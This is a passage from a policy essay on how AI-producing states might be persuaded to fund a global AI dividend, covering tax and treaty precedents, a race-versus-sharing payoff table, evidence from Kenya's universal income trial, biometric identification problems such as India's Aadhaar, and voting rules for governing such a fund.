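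Under the United Nations biodiversity convention, governments decided that large companies in these industries should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the fund. At least half of the money is meant to support Indigenous peoples and local communities. A company doesn't have to prove which sequence led to which product, so the fund avoids the problem of tracing individual contributions that makes paying for AI training data so difficult.

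But payment is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory at home. The fund opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution, $1,000 from a British start-up, that November. Low receipts are to be expected, because a company that pays alone gives its competitors an advantage. They are therefore weak evidence about whether the same formula would work if governments enforced it.

### Pillar One and the American exemption

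Governments came closer to a binding arrangement on corporate tax. Pillar One, a plan negotiated through the OECD, would have let countries tax part of the profits of large multinationals that had customers there, even if the companies had no office there. For companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%, these countries would have taxed a quarter of the profit above that margin.

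A company with €100 billion in revenue and €40 billion in profit would be taxed as before on its first €10 billion of profit. Market countries would share the right to tax a quarter of the other €30 billion, or €7.5 billion. If 0.01% of the company's sales were in Malawi, Malawi could tax €750,000 of profit. Most AI developers would owe nothing under this rule at present because their profits are too small.

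Negotiators of the OECD tax deal published a treaty in October 2023, but it has never taken effect. It needed ratification by countries home to most of the affected companies, which made US ratification necessary. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

The other half of the deal, a global minimum tax of 15%, was designed more cleverly. If a multinational's home country taxed it too lightly, other countries could collect the difference, so a tax haven gained little by refusing to take part. Many countries passed laws to adopt it. Then the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied these rules to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the system, and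 a wider group of more than 140 countries accepted an exemption in January 2026. Those countries can still charge American companies a minimum tax on profits made within their own borders.

Talks on a separate United Nations tax convention are due to produce a text in 2027, including a protocol on taxing services sold across borders, which could cover AI. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The convention may help its members coordinate their own taxes, but it cannot bind a country that does not join.

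### Why an AI-producing state might agree

A country with no AI industry cannot offer the reciprocity found in a pension treaty, so it would need to offer something else that an AI-producing state wants.

**Access to markets** is the most obvious candidate. AI companies need foreign customers to recover the cost of building their models. They also need legal permission to use foreign data, and Yelizarova asks why society should not exchange copyright exemptions for a share of the income. Countries could also give up their own AI taxes in return for a contribution to the fund. Under Pillar One, members would have dropped their taxes on digital services in a similar trade. But the United States then found it could get such taxes removed by threatening tariffs, without giving anything in return.

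**Dependence on suppliers** gives a few countries influence. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could offer financial benefits and greater protection to places such as Taiwan to secure chip supplies and support for export controls. This is a good reason to pay Taiwan, but it doesn't apply to countries that supply little the United States needs.

**Stability and safety** could justify payments to more countries. The United States spent about $13 billion on the Marshall Plan after the Second World War, partly to keep Western Europe out of the Soviet sphere and rebuild markets for American goods. An AI-producing state might also pay others to adopt safety rules and keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them. The most useful partners would be countries with advanced computers or AI developers, although a rule against dangerous AI works better if it covers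 every country.

**Migration** is a weaker reason, since most of the cash programmes that Clemens reviewed increased it.

### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

If countries do not know which of them will lead in AI, they might all want insurance against losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models this idea for companies. In the model, if no company has a clear lead, an early agreement to share the winnings can remove the pressure to neglect safety and leave every company better off on average.

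Suppose, as a simplified example, that two countries compete for a prize worth 100. If they race, they become careless, and there is a 20% chance that an accident destroys the prize. Assume that if they agree the winner will give the loser 30, winning matters less, so both are careful and the accident does not happen.

| Country | Average gain from racing | Average gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|
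| Either country, if their chances are equal | 40 | 50 |
| A leader with a 90% chance of winning | 72 | 66 |
| The leader's rival, with a 10% chance | 8 | 34 |

If two countries have equal chances of winning the AI race, both should sign an agreement to pay into a common fund. Once one is well ahead, it does better by refusing. Requiring a smaller payment might still persuade the leader to sign, but that payment might not be enough to stop the race.

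The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so it has little reason to insure itself against Malawi winning. It knows less about how it will fare against China, which companies will be profitable in ten years, or whether the profits will go to AI developers or chip makers. So there is still some room for this kind of bargain, mainly between the countries and companies that have a chance to win.

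### The case that none of this is enough

Sceptics can accept all these incentives and still doubt that they would produce a common fund. An AI-producing state can deal with each useful partner separately, giving Taiwan military support and Europe better trade terms, which is cheaper than paying every country. Low-income countries together produce less than 1% of the world's output, so AI companies would lose little revenue if they lost all their customers there.

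Promises may also become less credible as AI improves. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that advanced AI could make the leading state so powerful that it could break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other countries would foresee this and might not make concessions in return for its promises. International inspections and money held in escrow would help only while the leader still had something to lose.

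Benefit sharing can also become a way to control the countries it is supposed to help. Dennis and colleagues worry that an AI-producing state could restrict trade in AI and then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for obedience. A poor country that depended on an AI dividend might find it hard to vote against the state that paid for it.

Yelizarova argues that crises change what governments will accept. In 1944, after the Depression and during the Second World War, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. AI-producing states might want to support incomes abroad if AI destroyed enough jobs to threaten demand for their companies' products. But the Depression had led many governments to raise tariffs against one another, so a crisis could just as easily make states less generous. A plan prepared beforehand would improve the odds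 of an agreement, though nobody can say by how much.

### A treaty that states might sign

The sceptics are probably right that no present incentive would make the United States finance a large universal dividend. Judging by the precedents, a small contribution that grows over time looks more feasible. Governments accepted Article 82 when the payments were distant, the rates were low and they received rights to the outer seabed in return. The duty is also easy to calculate, because it depends on the value of production rather than reported profits.

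An AI treaty could copy that schedule and charge each AI-producing state a percentage of its AI companies' revenue. Revenue is harder to hide than profit, though the treaty would have to define which revenue counts as AI. Charging the full 7% on OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 would have raised about $7.4 billion a year, or 89 cents for each person on Earth. To raise $350 billion a year, the covered companies would need revenue of $5 trillion, about 4% of today's world output.

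By then the contribution would be large enough for voters to notice. A state can leave the Law of the Sea Convention on a year's notice, and AI-producing states would probably insist on a similar right before they signed. To keep them in, other members would need to offer a benefit that a state would lose by leaving, such as relief from AI taxes in a market as large as the European Union's.

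## How would an international fund be run, and how would it reach people?

If AI-producing states agreed to pay into a common fund, someone would still have to divide the money and deliver it. A farmer in Malawi may have no bank account, her children may have no birth certificates, and her government may want the money for itself. Supporters of a global AI dividend have written much more about why people deserve it than about how to pay it.

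### Two proposals with the details missing

The Windfall Trust grew out of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute's paper *The Windfall Trust* outlines a fund owned by all of humanity, in which everyone born on Earth has a share. Payments would start with the most economically vulnerable people and eventually give everyone a minimum income. Yelizarova also wants recurring payments to individuals, beginning in the poorest communities.

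Neither text explains who would appoint the managers, who would vote, or how the fund would identify people and pay them. The institute listed governance and payout methods among the topics it still had to research. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* mentions several possible legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, an Islamic charitable endowment and a Singapore company. The choice matters because members of an association can usually vote, while beneficiaries of a trust usually cannot but may be able to sue the trustees.

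OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* describes plans for the Windfall Trust to run national working groups on AI and the economy, plus an international one. These groups may provide more detail on how an international fund would work.

Yelizarova warns of a mistake Russia made after the Soviet Union fell, when it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few men became extremely rich. Yelizarova concludes that people must understand and trust a scheme before it starts. A simpler precaution would be to make each person's share impossible to sell.

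*How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by Equal Right, a non-profit that campaigns for a universal basic income, proposes a Global AI Commons Fund. The fund would combine AI tax revenue with shares in AI companies, then pay part of the money to "every eligible citizen" at state, national or global level. The rest would go to retraining, local economic development and public services.

The words "eligible" and "citizen" leave most of the difficult decisions open. A stateless person has no citizenship, and a fund that worked only at the national level might never pay the farmer. Equal Right doesn't say who would govern the fund. It cites Alaska as proof that such payments work, but Alaska pays fewer than a million people, who apply to their own state government.

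### Equal sums, the poorest first, or grants to governments

Equal payments are the easiest to explain and don't require measuring anyone's income. They would also be small. The Sanders payout would provide $42 a year per person, and a 7% charge on OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would provide 89 cents. India spent a little over a dollar per person enrolling people in its national identity system, so the first year's 89 cents might not even cover registration. A fund of that size would have to save up for several years or pay fewer people.

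Paying only the poorest tenth of humanity would make each payment ten times as large. The fund could test each household's income or pay everyone in poor districts. Household tests take time, can humiliate applicants and often miss the people who most need help. Choosing by district misses poor people in richer places. In Togo, researchers used mobile phone records and machine learning to direct emergency cash during the pandemic. They estimated that this wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than choosing by region, but the method has little data on people without phones.

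The third option is to pay governments. *The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Global Justice Fund financed by taxes on the world's richest people, not specifically by AI. According to the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There*, each government would receive the same amount per inhabitant to spend on climate investment, education and health. These "country dividends" would peak at about €1,900 per person around 2030–2040. Over the century they would average 8.8% of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2% in North America and Oceania.

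There is a good case for spending the money on public services, since a farmer with $42 cannot pay for a hospital on her own. The project estimates that education and health spending in poor countries returns 15–20% a year or more in higher productivity. But the farmer benefits only if her government spends the money well.

The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries for *Built on Shared Knowledge*. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

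The project's researchers suspect that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56% of respondents distrusted their own government. 55% preferred to pay more to fewer people in genuine need, and 64% would start in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty there. However, two thirds of respondents were under 35, and because the survey was online, it excluded people without reliable internet access, who would be among the first recipients.

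### The universal income trial in Kenya

The best evidence on long-term universal payments comes from two poor rural counties in Kenya. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups:

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term income | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years |
| Short-term income | 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years |
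| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

The charity GiveDirectly, where two of the researchers are unpaid directors, began paying people by mobile phone in 2018. The daily payment comes to $274 a year for each adult, or roughly $130 for each resident, because children receive nothing. The amount per resident is about three times the $42.

The researchers surveyed the villages again after almost two years, when all three paid groups had received about the same amount. In the long-term villages, business revenue after costs was more than 50% higher than in the comparison villages, and there were 25% more non-farm businesses. People did not work less overall, but many moved from paid farm work to running their own businesses. Fewer people reported depression, and household consumption was 5% higher, mostly because people ate more and better food.

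The lump sums had similar or possibly larger economic effects, while the short-term income did noticeably less for businesses. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who expect payments for years have more reason to save up for a large investment, such as opening a shop. If they are right, a global fund would do more good if people believed it would last.

GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) offers some evidence about longer periods. Early results from another of its Kenyan programmes show recipients spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. In a Ugandan programme that gave young people one-time grants, most of the gains had faded after nine years. They reappeared among men after twelve, during the pandemic, when grant recipients were better able to keep their jobs and income. The charity has an interest in positive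 findings, and the Kenyan results are not yet published.

None of this shows what would happen if everyone in a country received money at once. The long-term villages have about 5,000 people in total. Their shops could restock from elsewhere, and workers from other villages could take the wage jobs that recipients left. With nationwide payments, fewer workers and goods would be available from outside, so prices might rise. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one.

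The payments could also affect exchange rates. Paying $42 a year to each of Malawi's roughly 22 million people would bring in about $920 million annually, close to what the country earns from exporting goods. That would help Malawi pay for imported fuel and medicine, but it could also strengthen the currency, making Malawian tobacco harder to sell abroad.

The trial also provides little evidence of how migrants or governments would respond. People who moved into a village after enrolment were not eligible, and payments to 44 villages are probably too small to change how a government behaves. Paying people was unusually easy in Kenya because an estimated 96% of households already had a mobile money account in 2014.

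### Getting the money to one person

The farmer has to prove who she is before she can receive anything. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have identification, compared with nearly all adults in most other regions. Among adults without identification, 41% say they cannot buy a SIM card, which they would need for mobile money.

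The fund must then check that she has not registered twice. It can do this by comparing her fingerprints or irises with everyone else's. A worldwide register would hold about 6.4 times as many people as India's system, so it would have about 41 times as many pairs of people who might be mistaken for each other. The technology would have to be far more accurate to keep the number of false matches the same.

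World (formerly Worldcoin), a private company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has already tried to build such a register. It scans people's irises to show that each account belongs to a different person. Kenya suspended its operations in 2023, and in 2025 the country's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. Any global fund would need each country's permission to build a similar register.

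An international fund could rely on national registers instead of a single global one and accept some double payments. If one person in a hundred collected $42 twice, the fund would lose about 1% of its money. A stricter check that wrongly excluded one person in a hundred would save just as much, but it would do so by withholding $42 from people who had done nothing wrong.

Next, the farmer needs an account. According to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), 1.3 billion adults have none. About 900 million of them own a mobile phone, which leaves about 400 million with neither. In sub-Saharan Africa, 58% of adults have an account. CGAP's *Banking on Progress* adds that another 300 million people worldwide have accounts they do not use.

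When the money arrives on a recipient's phone, a local agent can exchange it for cash, usually for a fee. Fees could take up much of a small monthly payment, so a single yearly payment may be better. The fund also has to guard against theft by its own staff. In 2022, GiveDirectly lost about $900,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo after employees registering SIM cards for recipients helped steal the payments.

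Finally, she needs somewhere to complain if the money doesn't come. National courts often cannot help, because international organisations usually have legal immunity. Haitians who sued the United Nations over a cholera outbreak traced to its peacekeepers lost in American courts for this reason. The World Bank has a panel that investigates complaints from people harmed by its projects, but it cannot order compensation. A dividend fund would need a tribunal that could order payment, and local offices where people who cannot read could get help with an appeal.

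### What India learned from Aadhaar

India has the most experience with biometric checks on this scale. Its Aadhaar system gives each person a number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. It had issued almost 1.3 billion numbers by the time Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reviewed its use in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* (2022). According to the review, such checks can stop people from claiming twice or in the name of someone who does not exist. A shopkeeper can still scan a woman's finger and hand over less rice than she is owed.

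The same researchers, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, studied the introduction of Aadhaar checks for subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), they found that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The state had also cancelled the ration cards of supposed "ghost" beneficiaries. The Wire reports that close to 88% of the deleted cards in the researchers' sample survey belonged to genuine households.

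In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and fellow economists think even this account is too favorable. They call the result "pain without gain" because the stage of the reform that reduced corruption was short-lived. They and the researchers agree that the checks cut off people who were entitled to food.

Fingerprint readers work worst for people with worn hands, such as farm and construction workers. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* gives a failure rate of 6.5%, but its totals are inconsistent, and someone whose first scan fails may succeed on the second. In Andhra Pradesh, officials could instead take fingerprints on paper or have a trusted local person vouch for a recipient, which appears to have kept many people from losing their payments.

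India is still removing people from its lists. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that holders have three months to prove their eligibility and reactivate their cards. On 30 October, a minister said Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, and plans to use voter cards for welfare instead. But a recent revision of the voter rolls removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people, according to Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026). A global fund that accepted only one document would let whoever controls that document decide who gets paid.

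### Four hard cases

**Refugees** often have no papers from the country they fled and no right to papers where they live. The UN refugee agency registers many of them, and in Jordan it has let Syrians withdraw aid from cash machines with an iris scan. But registration can be dangerous. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the agency had shared data on Rohingya refugees with Bangladesh, which passed it to Myanmar, the country they had escaped from. The agency said it had asked the refugees for their consent. If grants go to governments, somebody must also decide whether a Sudanese refugee in Chad counts towards Chad's share or Sudan's.

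**Stateless people** are not citizens of any country. The UN refugee agency knows of about 4.4 million and believes there are many more. Some governments deliberately deny them papers, so a fund that relied on national registers would exclude them too. It could accept statements from neighbours or aid workers instead, though this would carry some risk of fraud.

**Children** make up about half of Malawi's population, so paying only adults, as the Kenyan trial does, would give large families much less per person. Paying parents for each child requires proof that the child exists. India now asks for Aadhaar for a children's scholarship scheme, but officials must accept other documents if a child has no Aadhaar number or a scan fails, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). Accepting other documents in those cases would be sensible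 for adults too.

**People in sanctioned countries** may qualify for the dividend but be impossible to pay, because banks fear breaking the law. Since December 2022, UN asset freezes have exempted humanitarian aid. A dividend for rich and poor alike might not count as humanitarian, and American sanctions have separate rules. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the UN flew in at least $2.9 billion in cash to keep aid going. In North Korea, no outsider could pay individuals without the government's cooperation. The fund could hold such people's money until they can collect it, if its charter stops anyone from spending it in the meantime.

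### How a government could take the money back

A recipient government can openly tax the dividend like other income, or charge a levy on mobile payments, as Ghana did from 2022 to 2025. Such taxes aren't necessarily wrong, since they may pay for schools. The government can also take money less visibly by making the fund exchange its dollars at an artificial official rate. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and two partner groups estimated that Syria's government diverted about half of every aid dollar exchanged this way in 2020.

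A government can also block payments by refusing to license the mobile money company or by banning the export of personal data. It can also offset them. If the farmer receives $42 from the fund and her government cuts her fertiliser subsidy by the same amount, she is no better off, yet auditors would find no money missing. Grants to governments have the same weakness, since the treasury can cut a health ministry's ordinary budget when the ministry receives a grant.

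Audits work better against theft. In an Indonesian experiment, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of an audit of village road projects from 4% to 100%, and missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, though a good deal still went missing. Publicity may also help. In the early 1990s, Ugandan schools received only about 13% of the grants the central government set aside for them. The government then began publishing the amounts in newspapers, and by 2001 more than 80% was reaching schools, although other reforms probably contributed.

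Finding theft can also lead donors to withhold money from a fund, which can give its managers a reason to look less hard. The inspector general of the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, identified about $34 million in misused grants, a tiny part of the billions the fund had paid out. After news reports about this in January 2011, Germany suspended its contributions. That November the fund cancelled its next round of grants for lack of money.

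The Global Justice Project would attach strong conditions to its country dividends, mostly based on measured results such as emissions, education and health spending, and inequality. Governments could choose how to achieve these results. But a government paid for good statistics has a motive to manipulate them, and cutting off its dividend would also hurt its citizens. The harm to citizens is a stronger objection when the dividend is paid to individuals, because the farmer would lose her $42 for something her finance minister did.

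### Who would control the fund

Each IMF member gets the same small number of basic votes, plus many more based on its financial contribution, which depends mainly on the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and Malawi about 0.06%. Because the most important decisions need 85%, the United States can block them alone. Allocating votes by contribution in an AI fund would give the United States far more power, with roughly 72% of the votes if contributions followed computing capacity. The American government of the day, or AI companies with influence over it, would then be the most likely to capture the fund. However, an AI-producing state may refuse to pay into a fund that it does not control.

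One vote per state, as in the UN General Assembly, has the opposite fault. The 129 smallest members could form a two-thirds majority with about 8% of the world's population, and a rich country could win over their governments cheaply. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rises by 59% while the country sits on the UN Security Council. Governments that receive grants could also vote together to weaken audits. Voting by population would avoid the bias towards small states, but India and China, with just over a third of the world's people, could together block any two-thirds majority.

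The Global Fund's long-standing rules split its board's 20 votes equally between two groups. One is made up of donor governments, foundations and companies, and the other of recipient governments, charities and communities affected by the diseases. If the board cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two thirds of each group, so four members of either can block it. Neither group can capture such a board alone, but donors can still threaten to leave, and some organisations on the recipients' side benefit from the grants they vote on. A dividend fund would also need people to represent hundreds of millions of scattered recipients. Their governments would volunteer, but those governments may also be taxing the payments. Choosing some members by lottery from the people who receive the money would make those seats harder to capture, but nobody has tried this in a fund of that size.

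In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, 52% wanted a small team of experts to run a new fund, while 69% wanted a large representative council once it reached global scale. Nearly half would choose the council's members mainly for their expertise, a third would elect them and 11% would let governments appoint them. Experts may well manage the investments better, but anyone who wants to control the fund would then have reason to target whoever appoints them.

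Leaving the board with less to decide would help. If the charter fixes an equal payment for everyone, a captured board cannot reward friendly countries. Paying the poorest first does more good per dollar but requires constant decisions about who is poorest, and grants with conditions require even more decisions. A fund could limit this discretion by ranking districts with a published formula and paying every resident of the selected districts. Changes to the formula could require the consent of both donors and recipients and take effect only after a few years.
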